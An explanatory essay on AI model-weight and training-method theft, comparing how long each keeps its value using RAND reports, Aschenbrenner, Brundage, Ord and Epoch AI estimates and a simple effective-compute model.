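# How long stolen AI model weights and stolen training methods keep their value

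## What a thief gets from stolen weights and from stolen methods

Companies that build large AI models guard both the weights, a file of learned numbers that makes up the finished model, and the methods used to train it. Stolen weights give a thief a working system immediately, but that system stays as it was when stolen while other developers build better ones. A thief who copies the methods must still train a model before having anything to run, but can reuse those methods on later models. How long either theft stays valuable depends on how fast other developers improve their models.

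### Weights, and what it takes to run them

A large language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and returns a guess at what comes next. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation, and they start out random. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the developer's computers feed the model text in small pieces called tokens (about four to every three words), compare each guess with what actually followed, and shift the weights slightly towards a better guess. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a current model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them to process each token. In post-training, the next stage, the company trained separate specialist versions for fields such as mathematics and coding, first on selected examples and then by reinforcement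 learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its scores determine how the weights change. Finally, it trained a single model to imitate all the specialists, which is called distillation.

Weights attract thieves because they contain the result of all the work that went into training a model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research institute RAND (2024), compares what it takes to produce weights with what it takes to use them. Producing them takes data, good methods and a great deal of computing. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-4 took thousands of chip-years and reportedly cost $78 million, and the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. The report lists only two requirements for using a copy: computing power to run the model, which RAND estimates at under half a cent per thousand tokens, and the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation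 into which the weights fit.

A mid-sized company could afford the hardware to run a stolen copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a set of instructions for an open-source program that runs models, gives the size of the model's file as about 960 gigabytes. That is too much for one unit of four NVIDIA GB200 chips, so an operator has to link two units. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* describes a set-up on eight B200 chips that accepts inputs of up to a million tokens. On the older H200 chip, NVIDIA caps the input at about 86,000 tokens for lack of memory, though vLLM's instructions reach 800,000 on eight H200s. A thief would need far more chips to serve millions of paying customers, but may not have any customers to serve.

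RAND's short list leaves out engineers, who matter a good deal on unusual hardware. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (Huang, 2026) describes getting the smaller model of the same family to run on AMD's MI250, a chip that doesn't natively support the compressed number format used for most of the model's weights. An early version seemed to work, producing about 60 tokens a second, but its output was wrong because one routine returned zeros and another returned blocks of results in scrambled order. The first corrected version produced about 15 tokens a second. Reaching 88.6 for a single request took many more repairs and redesigned routines, along with twice as many processors. Huang could build on public documentation and open-source serving software. A thief with an unreleased model might have neither, unless they also stole the developer's code.

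### Methods, and how to measure them

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, uses the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, and sorts them into three groups.

- Training-time insights improve a model before and during pre-training. One example is the finding that some developers had been building models too large and training them on too little text for the computing they spent.
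- Post-training insights improve a model that already exists. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer.
- Inference insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or more capable in use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which saves time.

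The definition excludes weights, raw data and anything already public. What it covers varies widely in size, from insights that fit into a few sentences to complete training pipelines that can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, their scheme for sorting the answers also included knowledge of what does *not* work. Such knowledge can be expensive to acquire. DeepSeek said the final training run of its earlier V3 model cost $5.6 million, not counting the preceding research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. A thief who takes the methods skips much of that research but still has to pay for the training run, and needs data and people able to carry it out.

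Compute is a convenient unit for measuring what a training method is worth to its holder. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, used to train a model. Suppose a developer with 10,000 chips needs 100 days to train a model to some level of performance. If it acquires a method that halves the compute needed for that level, it can finish in 50 days, or spend the full 100 days training a model that would previously have required 20,000 chips. Its training compute over the 100 days is the same as before, but its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, has doubled.

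A stolen training method is worth more to a thief who already owns more chips. A method that doubles training efficiency gives someone with 100 chips the equivalent of 100 more, which is still too few to train a leading model. Stolen weights are most useful to a thief who could never have afforded a training run, because they make one unnecessary.

Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods cut the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better pre-training methods doubled effective compute every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a factor of about 2.7 a year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that effective compute has a meaning only relative to a chosen measure of performance, such as a model's error in predicting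 held-out text. A method could improve that measure as much as doubling the compute would, but improve performance at writing software by less.

### What a weights file reveals about how the model was made

If the weights gave away the methods, the two thefts would be one. They overlap, but not by much.

The architecture is the most exposed part. RAND thought that a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. Answers to a forum question, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, give more detail. A weights file at least lists the blocks of numbers and their sizes, and it often gives each block a descriptive name, so an engineer can guess what most of the blocks do. If the file doesn't show a detail, such as which standard mathematical function sits between the layers, the engineer can try each option and see which works best. The respondents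 disagreed about how well this would work for a model with many novel parts. One put the effort at anywhere from "many person-months" to millions of person-years, a range that reflects how little is known, and added that in practice whoever can take the weights can probably take some of the code too.

A finished weights file does not record most of the rest of the recipe, including the order in which the developer presented the data, how it filtered them, what settings it changed partway through training and which experiments failed. *Puro-2B* (2026), a paper on training a small model cheaply, separates "open-weight" releases, which outsiders can download and run, from "open-recipe" releases, which also include the data and code needed to repeat the training. Most well-known families of downloadable models are of the first kind. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was one example. Anyone could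 download its weights, and DeepSeek had described its approach in a paper, but Hugging Face still set up a project, *Open R1*, to build what its organisers called the "missing pieces" of the pipeline. A contributor to *DeepSeek-R1*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, noted that DeepSeek had withheld, among other things, the code for processing the data and training the model.

Researchers have started to recover some of the missing information from weights. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's weights before and after fine-tuning (a short round of extra training on narrower data) and searched public web text for documents that would produce the same change. On a task of sorting news articles, a model trained on the selected documents reached 80% accuracy, against 65% with randomly chosen text and 88%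 for the benchmark the researchers were trying to match. *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much of a model's fine-tuning data came from each source. In the best case, its estimates were off by an average of about 5 percentage points for BERT and 10 for GPT-2, both small, old models. Both techniques need the weights from before the fine-tuning as well as after, and they recover information about the data used in a late stage of training, not the pre-training recipe of a large model.

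Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that weights reveal the architecture "but not much else", unless the developer trained the model on its internal documents, in which case a thief could ask the model about them. A reader replied that developers are unlikely to include such documents in the training data. It is hard to tell who is right without access to a developer's data, and the answer could differ from one company to the next. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, which seems about right.

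### Relative value and absolute capability

The claim that stolen weights "lose their value" when better models appear combines two effects, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) help separate in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They imagine a "Capability X" that a model has once its performance passes a fixed level. As chips get cheaper and methods improve, the biggest spender reaches that level first, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual. They call this the access effect. Over the same period, a fixed budget buys better and better performance, which they call the performance effect, so by the time the individual reaches X, the biggest spender is well past it.

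A stolen copy of a model's weights does not change, so each month it falls further behind the frontier (the most capable models in existence at a given date) and loses relative value. Ten years later it can still do everything it could do on the day of the theft, provided somebody still has chips to run it on.

Rival developers care mainly about relative value. Pilz and colleagues give algorithmic trading as an extreme case, since a trader's slight edge in speed makes money only while it lasts. A stolen model helps a company that competes to sell the best model only while it beats what the company could build or download itself. That may be a much shorter time than the model takes to look outdated to the public. Resale value is also relative. Banerjee doubts that another government would pay much for a stolen model if open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to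 download, trail the frontier by only a couple of months.

A thief who wants one harmful capability, such as help with a particular weapon or a tool for breaking into a particular kind of system, loses little if the stolen model is behind the frontier, as long as it is good enough for the job. The thief can also fine-tune away the model's safeguards, as Banerjee notes, and run it with no developer watching. A stolen copy therefore has some value even when the same model is sold to the public with safeguards.

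Two things do change for this thief over time. First, the thief loses exclusivity once an open-weight model of equal ability is available. The theft then provides nothing the thief could not have had for free, although the danger to everyone else has grown because many more people now have the capability. Second, defences may improve. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use stronger models to find and close security holes before people with weaker models exploit them. An old stolen model would then be as able as ever but would have fewer holes to exploit. They do not expect this to work everywhere, and warn that in biology even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one.

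### Shelf life

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a method's shelf life as the time for which the insight stays "differentially valuable". They split it into two parts: how long before something better supersedes the insight, and how long before another party discovers it independently. They write that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others might do so for years, but they offer no measurements.

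A superseded method is of little use to anybody, but a method can be rediscovered without being superseded, in which case it may be as useful as ever but is no longer secret. DeepSeek's models show how unevenly methods are superseded, although the company published these techniques and a thief would have gained nothing by taking them. DeepSeek-AI reports that between V3 and V4 the company kept its way of dividing the model into many small "experts", with minor adjustments, and left its technique for predicting several tokens at once unchanged. It redesigned the attention mechanism, which governs how the model relates distant parts of a text, and adopted a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. A complete copy of the V3 recipe would therefore have been partly out of date one generation later.

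Weights fit the first part of the definition easily but the second only loosely. Other developers won't independently arrive at the same trillion numbers, but they will build models that do the same things, which is enough to end the exclusivity for most purposes.

Stolen weights or methods give a thief an advantage only until it would have developed equivalents itself. If a developer steals a technique that its own researchers would have found the following spring, it gains only the months until then, even if the technique stays in use for a decade.

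## The case that methods outlast weights, and the replies

The value of stolen methods depends on how far behind the thief was. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks Chinese developers would be years behind if American companies kept their secrets. His June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, argues that China would gain little by stealing GPT-4 "without the underlying recipe". He adds that the methods American companies were then working on could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. Aschenbrenner had a financial stake in his forecasts. According to Lawfare, he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on them.

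### From a lead in years to a multiple of compute

The argument rests on four premises:

1. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by about half an order of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so half of one is a factor of about 3.2.
2. Nearly all the new methods come from a few leading companies, which have stopped publishing them.
3. If American companies keep their secrets, they will be years ahead of Chinese developers.
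4. Chinese developers will have enough chips and electricity to use whatever they steal.

Aschenbrenner bases the yearly rate on two records of past progress. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, an earlier essay in the series, cites research on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The compute needed to reach a fixed result on the test fell by about that factor every year from 2012 to 2021, or roughly 100-fold over four years. For language models, he uses a similar estimate from the research group Epoch AI, covering 2012 to 2023.

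He doesn't spell out how this rate leads to 10 or 100 times the compute, but it implies that a developer L years ahead in methods needs 10^(0.5L) times less compute than the laggard for the same result. A lead of six months is worth 1.8 times the compute, one year 3.2 times, two years 10 times and four years 100 times. Aschenbrenner's range therefore needs a lead of two to four years, unless other kinds of progress make up the difference. The value of a lead is also sensitive to the rate. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a range of 5 to 14 months per doubling, so a two-year lead could be worth 28 times the compute at the fastest rate or 3.3 times at the slowest.

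Aschenbrenner also counts on progress from "unhobbling", his word for techniques that get more out of a trained model, such as having it reason step by step or use tools. He cites a survey by Epoch AI, which found that on many benchmarks such techniques typically improve results by as much as using 5 to 30 times the compute would. He also expected developers to run short of useful internet text to train on. A rival without new methods for getting past that shortage would then be stuck however many chips it had, so the value of those methods can't be expressed as an amount of compute.

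Ten times the compute is a large advantage. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that GPT-4 had perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and did better by about one standard deviation of human scores on exams that people also take. Aschenbrenner compares the advantage with the effect of American export controls on Nvidia chips, which he thinks roughly triple the cost of compute for Chinese developers. By his figures, one year's worth of leaked methods would cancel out that increase.

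*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes the estimates of steady exponential progress, partly by arguing that many improvements are optimisations for one hardware setup or one size of model. This work continues because the setup keeps changing, but each round can yield only limited gains. If much of the measured progress is of this kind, a thief with different chips would have to redo some of the stolen optimisations.

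### Whether the lead is years long

The premise that American companies will be years ahead has held up worst since 2024. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main contest over large language models. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he thought the leading American companies were somewhat further ahead of DeepSeek, but largely because they had more compute. If the gap in methods was about six months, the secrets were worth less than a doubling of compute at Aschenbrenner's rate.

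The new methods he expected also reached China quickly. He predicted that the next breakthrough would come from reinforcement learning, synthetic data or self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself, and that it would become one of America's most prized secrets. OpenAI announced o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek published R1, which used a similar approach, four months later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports that R1 and the earlier V3 were competitive with leading American models on several benchmarks, with about a tenth of the training compute and budget. A developer that can do this is unlikely to be years behind in methods.

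This example is imperfect evidence. OpenAI must have been working on o1 for some time before announcing it, so its real lead was longer than four months. DeepSeek may have succeeded partly by distilling another company's stronger model, which doesn't require knowing how that company built it. The budget figure also covers only a final training run, whereas analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put DeepSeek's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

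A small gap also fits what Aschenbrenner predicted if security did not improve. He wrote that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. Chinese models would have caught up whether their developers stole the methods or worked them out themselves, and outsiders can't easily tell which happened. Any theft was worth little if the developers were about to find the methods anyway.

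Companies also still publish more of their methods than he expected. American companies keep most of theirs secret, but DeepSeek still described its own in detail when it released V4 in 2026. Any developer can start from what DeepSeek publishes, which reduces the lead that other companies can gain through secrecy.

### Which thieves can use a method

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing two years after Aschenbrenner, come close to his conclusion. They contrast the immediate capability that stolen weights provide with the "generative advantage" of an insight, which its holder can reuse in later models. They consider certain insights, in some respects, more strategically valuable than any single model, provided the thief has the compute, data and engineers to act on them. A thief without these might still sell an insight to someone better equipped, or use it to close one particular gap.

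Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this argument, but it is not a finding of their research. Twenty experts in AI and security contributed to RAND's workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten in person and ten in writing, and the researchers interviewed eight experts individually. The discussion centred on what counts as an algorithmic insight, who could steal one and which defences would help. The experts rated how feasible different kinds of theft were and how well defences worked against them, but not how much a stolen insight would be worth or how long it would stay useful. The researchers explicitly declined to quantify the impact of particular thefts.

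The main example used to argue that methods outlast weights is reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to this argument, someone who had obtained the core techniques before publication could have improved any large language model they were able to train, and the advantage would have compounded with every generation. More accurately, the advantage would have recurred. If a method doubles the efficiency of training one model and then of training its successor, the holder has a twofold advantage each time, not a fourfold advantage the second time. The advantage would compound only if the holder used the first gain to improve the next model, for example by spending the resulting revenue on chips.

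The history of that technique also shows why the condition matters. Researchers published the core idea in 2017, and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT paper described using it to make a language model follow instructions. *From GPT-4 to AGI* reports that human raters liked a small model trained this way as much as one more than 100 times larger without the training. But somebody who stole the idea in 2016 would have waited years for a language model good enough to use it on, and by then anyone could have read about it.

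Aschenbrenner and Brundage disagree about whether China meets the condition. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip gives a third to a half as much performance for the money as an equivalent Nvidia chip, which he doesn't regard as a serious obstacle. He also points out that in a decade China has added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Brundage expects limited access to chips to hold Chinese developers back as long as the American government keeps its export controls, because training runs will come to cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. If he is right, stolen methods are worth less to China than Aschenbrenner thinks, even if they stay secret from everyone else for years.

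### When running the model is the main expense

The value of stolen weights depends on how much of a model's ability comes from training. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggested that this share may be shrinking. OpenAI's o1 did better on difficult mathematics when it used more compute on each problem, and a thief who copies the weights doesn't get that compute. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers what would happen if training compute stayed near the level of GPT-4 while developers used 100 times more compute to run their models. Stealing the weights would save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. Ord estimates that better methods and cheaper chips together cut that cost about fourfold a year. The compute for training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, so after two years the thief would save about $5 million.

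The thief would still have to pay for running the model. Ord gives an approximate formula for all the compute a model uses over its life, leaving out constant factors:

total compute ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

Stealing a model's weights saves the thief its post-training and its pre-training, whose compute scales with the number of weights multiplied by the number of training tokens. Running the model takes more compute than pre-training it once it has generated more tokens than its training data contained. With Ord's round figures for a GPT-4-level model, 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, that happens after 10 billion questions. If the model needs 100 times more tokens for each answer, it happens after 100 million.

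The argument is therefore strong only for a thief who wants to serve the public. A thief who just asks a million questions, at 100,000 tokens each, uses about 1% as much compute as pre-training did, so the stolen weights still save nearly the whole cost. Ord acknowledges that the argument depends on scale, and says running costs would dominate for a thief who used the model about as heavily as people use the leading ones.

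His other assumption is that training compute has levelled off. He was responding to press reports in late 2024 that attempts to build models much larger than GPT-4 had disappointed, and he was not sure whether the growth had stopped or only slowed. The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and Brundage guesses that it has many trillions of weights, while Ord uses a round figure of one trillion for a GPT-4-level model. In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still put the growth in training compute for frontier models at about fivefold a year, though a long-run average could hide a recent slowdown.

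DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits Ord's assumption better. The 2026 model uses 49 billion weights for each token and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. Under the common rule of thumb of six operations per token for each weight in use, pre-training took about 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released three years earlier, range from 8 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^25. But DeepSeek has less compute than its American rivals, so its choices are poor evidence about theirs. Developers of leading closed models seldom publish the figures needed to check. Training compute seems unlikely to have stayed flat across the industry, although it may have for some developers.

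Even if pre-training has levelled off, weights could regain their value in another way that Ord also describes. A developer can have a model reason at length to produce better answers, then train a new model to give those answers without the long reasoning. The new model's weights then hold the benefit of that reasoning, and a thief who copies them gets it too. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned in this way. After 40 days of training, it had a rating of 5,185 when it searched through possible moves and 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional, when it played without search. A thief who took only the network would have had a professional-level player that needed very little compute to run, and could have added a search program to recover the rest of its strength.

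DeepSeek's distillation of its V4 specialists into a single model had a partly similar effect. A thief who copies that model's weights also gets what the specialists learned.

### What a buyer would pay for stolen weights

A thief who can't make much use of a stolen model might hope to sell it. In a post that he describes as hastily written, Banerjee doubts that another government would pay $100 million or more for one, partly because open-weight models a couple of months behind are free. A buyer also couldn't easily recover the price by selling access to the public, since the original developer has more chips and lower costs, and could release the model itself if it hadn't already. Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research.

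A free model lowers the price of a stolen one more if buyers can partly or fully close the gap by running the free model for longer. Ord's rule of thumb is that using ten times as much compute to run a model is worth about five times as much pre-training compute. An open-weight model with a tenth of the stolen model's pre-training compute would then need about 27 times as much compute per answer to match it. A buyer with a few thousand questions would do better to pay for the extra compute than to spend $100 million, but a buyer with billions of questions might not.

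The rule is rough, as Ord says. Extra running time helps most where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and many of the techniques for using it stop helping after a point. Where longer reasoning doesn't help, the buyer of a stolen model gets abilities that the free one can't match with any amount of compute, until a better open-weight model appears. Some buyers, such as an intelligence agency, would pay well for even a few months of that. Banerjee's doubts are more convincing for a buyer who wants to make money.

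### Whether to guard the asset that lasts or the one that is easier to guard

Brundage disagrees with Aschenbrenner about what to protect, but his case doesn't depend on methods going out of date sooner than weights. He argues that methods are valuable only because people use them on computing hardware, either to make better weights or to get more out of the weights they have. He concludes that the weights of the most capable models deserve most of the security effort. That conclusion also depends on governments being able to control who gets the chips, which he thinks relatively feasible. Otherwise, a developer that steals a training method and owns enough chips will make capable weights of its own, however secure American data centres are. The conclusion also requires that weights be much easier to protect than methods.

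He has a good case for the last assumption. Weight files are very large, and an operator can limit how much data leaves a building. Few people, even among a company's researchers, need direct access to the weights, so restricting it disrupts little work. But a method can be short enough to state in a sentence or two, and employees remember it when they move to a competitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism behind modern language models, which is one of the most important ideas in the field and can be explained in conversation.

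Protecting weights against a determined state is still difficult. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who thought in 2024 that China could probably steal a company's weights if it made this its top priority, even after the company had run a crash programme to improve its security. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) claims that proven technology is already enough to build data centres that protect models from the most advanced states. These data centres are for running finished models, though, and a developer also has to protect the weights during training and testing.

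Aschenbrenner is more hopeful than Brundage about keeping methods secret. He reckons that only dozens of people at a company need to know how to implement a given breakthrough, even if many more know the general idea. Trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He would accept research at 90% of its present speed to keep a lead. Brundage gives a 50% slowdown as an example of what would be too much for a company only months ahead of its competitors. Neither has measured how much strict secrecy would slow research, so they may disagree more about the size of the slowdown than about the principle. RAND's experts had a similar argument. Most of those who wanted strong measures accepted that they would be expensive, and most of those who emphasised the expense accepted that there was a need. The measures at the highest of RAND's five security levels for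 insights include travel restrictions and on-site living quarters.

The value of a defence is the harm a theft would do multiplied by how much the defence reduces the chance of theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing a company's methods would do 100 units of harm and losing its weights would do 30. A security programme for the methods lowers the chance of theft from 90% to 80%, which prevents 10 units of harm on average. A programme for the weights that costs the same lowers the chance from 60% to 10%, which prevents 15. The company should pay for the second programme first, even though losing its methods would do more harm. Aschenbrenner could therefore be right about which asset is more valuable, and Brundage could still be right about where to spend the money.

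A technique that stays useful for longer can be harder to keep secret for its whole useful life. If a secret has a 5% chance of leaking each month, it has a 74% chance of surviving six months but only a 29% chance of surviving two years. A company can reasonably hope to protect a technique that will be obsolete within a few months. A technique that would stay useful for years is more valuable, but it is also likely to leak before it goes out of date. Brundage allows for this when he says that some algorithmic secrets are probably worth protecting "for at least some period of time".

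Aschenbrenner thinks that methods need strong protection years before weights do, because companies were already developing the important ones in 2024. He still wanted work on securing weights to begin immediately, because it could require new hardware and differently designed data centres, which take time to prepare.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each company decide how strongly to protect its weights and its insights. In their example, a company protects its weights against leading state-sponsored groups but its insights only against individual professional hackers. Protecting insights more strongly than weights would make less sense under their scheme, because each level of security for insights includes the corresponding measures for weights. One reason for including them is that weights reveal some of the methods used to produce them, so a company that wants to keep its methods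 secret has to guard its weights too.

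## A simple model of how each asset loses value

A thief can trail the frontier because its methods are old, because it has too few chips, or both. A short calculation shows how each kind of gap affects the value of stolen weights and methods. It is an illustration with round numbers, not a forecast or a published result. It assumes that effective compute alone determines how capable an AI model is, and it uses four quantities:

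- *a* is the yearly factor of algorithmic progress.
- *c* is the yearly factor by which training compute grows, for the thief as well as for everyone else.
- *τ* (the Greek letter tau) is the number of years by which the thief's methods trail those of the frontier developer.
- *K* is the frontier developer's training compute divided by the thief's.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give about 3 for *a* and 5 for *c*, though other estimates of *a* differ a good deal. *K* depends on the thief. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The methods lag is the hardest to estimate, because Brundage's account implies months and Aschenbrenner's implies years. The main example uses *a* = 3, *c* = 5, *τ* = 1 and *K* = 5.

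### How long stolen weights last

Let the frontier developer's best model have an effective compute of 1 at the time of the theft. After *t* years, the developer's newest model has an effective compute of (*ac*)^*t*. The thief's own newest model has

(*ac*)^*t* ÷ (*K* × *a*^*τ*)

because the thief has *K* times less compute and uses methods that are *τ* years old. The stolen snapshot, meaning the copy of the weights as they stood when taken, stays at 1. The thief's own models reach that level after *L* years, where

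*L* = (*τ* ln *a* + ln *K*) ÷ (ln *a* + ln *c*)

and ln is the natural logarithm. The first bracket is the gap that the thief has to close, and the second is how much of it the thief closes in a year. In the main example, the thief starts 15 times behind and improves 15-fold a year, so *L* is exactly 12 months. After that it could have trained an equally good model itself. *L* is also the thief's ordinary lag behind the frontier, so a stolen model can save a thief at most the time by which it was already behind.

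Faster algorithmic progress can make stolen weights lose their value either sooner or later, depending on how far the thief lags in compute and in methods. The compute lag is ln *K* ÷ ln *c* years, which is how long ago the frontier developer had as much compute as the thief has now. *L* is a weighted average of this lag and the methods lag, and faster algorithmic progress gives more weight to the methods lag. A thief who is further behind in chips than in methods therefore catches up with the snapshot sooner. If the thief is further behind in methods, catching up takes longer, because each year of methods lag now represents a larger gap. This assumes that the methods lag, measured in years, stays the same when progress speeds up.

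Many thieves will get less than *L* years out of a snapshot. If open-weight models reach the same level before the thief's own models do, the snapshot's shelf life is the open-weight lag instead of *L*. A thief also gets less time from an older snapshot. In the main example, a thief who takes a model six months after its developer finished training it has only six months before the thief's own models are as good.

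### Two other ways to measure the loss

After *t* years, the newest models have (*ac*)^*t* times the snapshot's effective compute. With *a* = 3 and *c* = 5, that is 15 times after one year and 225 times after two. This ratio measures the snapshot's value relative to the newest models, but doesn't show whether the thief could now do without it.

The compute needed to reproduce the snapshot from scratch, using the newest methods, falls by a factor of *a* each year. Its half-life is 12 ln 2 ÷ ln *a* months, which is 7.6 months for *a* = 3 and 4.6 months for *a* = 6. The cost in money falls faster because chips also improve. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year as it did the year before, which would give the cost a half-life of 5.8 months for *a* = 3.

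This half-life differs from the shelf life of stolen weights. Its formula contains neither *K* nor *τ*, so it is the same for every thief. In the main example, the compute needed to reproduce the snapshot halves in 7.6 months, but the best model the thief could make on its own by then still has only 37% of the snapshot's effective compute.

### What stolen methods add

Stolen training methods multiply the thief's effective compute by *a*^*τ*, which is 3 in the main example. This cuts the thief's lag by *τ* ln *a* ÷ (ln *a* + ln *c*) years, or 4.9 months, from 12 months to 7.1. The rest of the lag comes from the thief's shortage of chips, and better methods can't remove it if the frontier developer has the same methods. Epoch AI makes the same point about copying in general, that a trick that helps both sides equally doesn't narrow a tenfold gap in compute.

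How long the threefold gain lasts depends on why the thief was a year behind. The thief may rely on learning from others, with each new method reaching it a year late through publications, new employees or guesswork. In that case, it would within a year have learned everything it stole anyway. A training run started on the day of the theft gets the full factor of 3 compared with no theft. A run started six months later gets a factor of 1.7, and one started after 12 months gains nothing. A thief that starts a new run every six months would get two better models from the theft.

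But the thief may do as much research as the frontier developer and be a year behind only because it started a year later. The stolen methods then move its whole research programme forward by a year. It builds on them at the same pace as before, and keeps the threefold gain for as long as both developers continue to improve at that rate.

The table shows the main example under both assumptions. Each figure is the effective compute of the best model available to that party, as a multiple of the snapshot's, leaving out training time.

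| Months after the theft | Frontier developer | Thief, no theft | Thief with stolen weights | Thief with stolen methods, gain fades | Thief with stolen methods, gain lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.07 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 3.9 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 24 | 225 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |

Stolen weights are more useful than stolen methods for about the first seven months. After that, a thief who builds on stolen methods can train a model better than the stolen weights. If the thief would have learned the methods anyway, stealing them never helps it more than stealing the weights would have, and after a year neither theft gives it any advantage.

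Most real developers probably both do their own research and learn from others. Suppose that a share *f* of the thief's yearly progress, measured in logarithms, comes from its own research. After the theft, this research improves the stolen methods by a factor of *a*^*f* a year. The methods the thief would have had without the theft improve by the full factor of *a* a year, so they gradually catch up, and the advantage disappears after *τ* ÷ (1 − *f*) years. With a methods lag *τ* of one year, the advantage lasts one year if the thief does no research of its own, two years if half its progress comes from its own research, and five years if four-fifths does. The argument that methods outlast weights therefore applies best to a thief with a strong research programme.

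Faster algorithmic progress increases the gain from stolen methods but doesn't necessarily make it last longer. With *a* = 6, the first training run after the theft gets a factor of 6 instead of 3. If the thief would have learned the methods anyway, the gain still falls to nothing after 12 months, because its duration depends only on how long the methods would have taken to reach the thief without the theft.

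A thief also can't use stolen methods immediately. Epoch AI points out that even a developer who instantly understood a rival's methods would need a new training run, lasting perhaps three months, while the rival kept improving. The developer may need further experiments to get the methods to work. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that copying doesn't remove the need for experiments.

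Suppose these experiments take three months and the thief would have learned the methods anyway. The gain for its first run drops from 3 to 2.3 with *a* = 3, and from 6 to 3.8 with *a* = 6. If getting the methods to work takes as long as the methods lag, the theft is worth nothing, which could easily happen to a thief only three months behind.

### Thieves with more or less compute

Changing the thief's share of compute greatly affects the value of weights but not the multiplier from methods. The next table keeps the methods lag at one year and compute growth at fivefold.

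| Frontier developer's compute relative to the thief's (*K*) | Algorithmic progress (*a*) | Months until the thief matches the stolen weights | Multiplier from stolen methods | Months that methods cut from the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7.9 | 3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 8.8 | 6 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 | 3 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 3 | 22 | 3 | 4.9 |
| 50 | 6 | 20 | 6 | 6.3 |

With *K* = 50, stolen weights stay better than the thief's own models for about 22 months, while stolen methods still cut its lag by only 4.9 months. Even if the gain from the methods lasted, the thief would need about 17 months to train a model as good as the snapshot, so a thief short of compute gains more from weights. With *K* = 2, the thief can train such a model about three months after stealing the methods if the gain lasts, or about five months after the theft if it fades. This thief gains much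 less from weights because it would have matched them on its own in about eight months.

Doubling *a* from 3 to 6 changes the shelf life of the weights very little. It shortens the shelf life by two months for the thief with the least compute and lengthens it by about one month for the thief with the most. The shelf life stays the same in the main example, because that thief is exactly a year behind in both chips and methods. The multiplier from methods, however, doubles in every case.

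The methods lag affects the value of stolen methods much more than the value of stolen weights. Suppose *a* = 3 and the thief has a tenth of the frontier developer's compute. Increasing the lag from six months to three years raises the stolen methods' multiplier from 1.7 to 27, but it only about doubles how long stolen weights last, from about 13 months to about 26.

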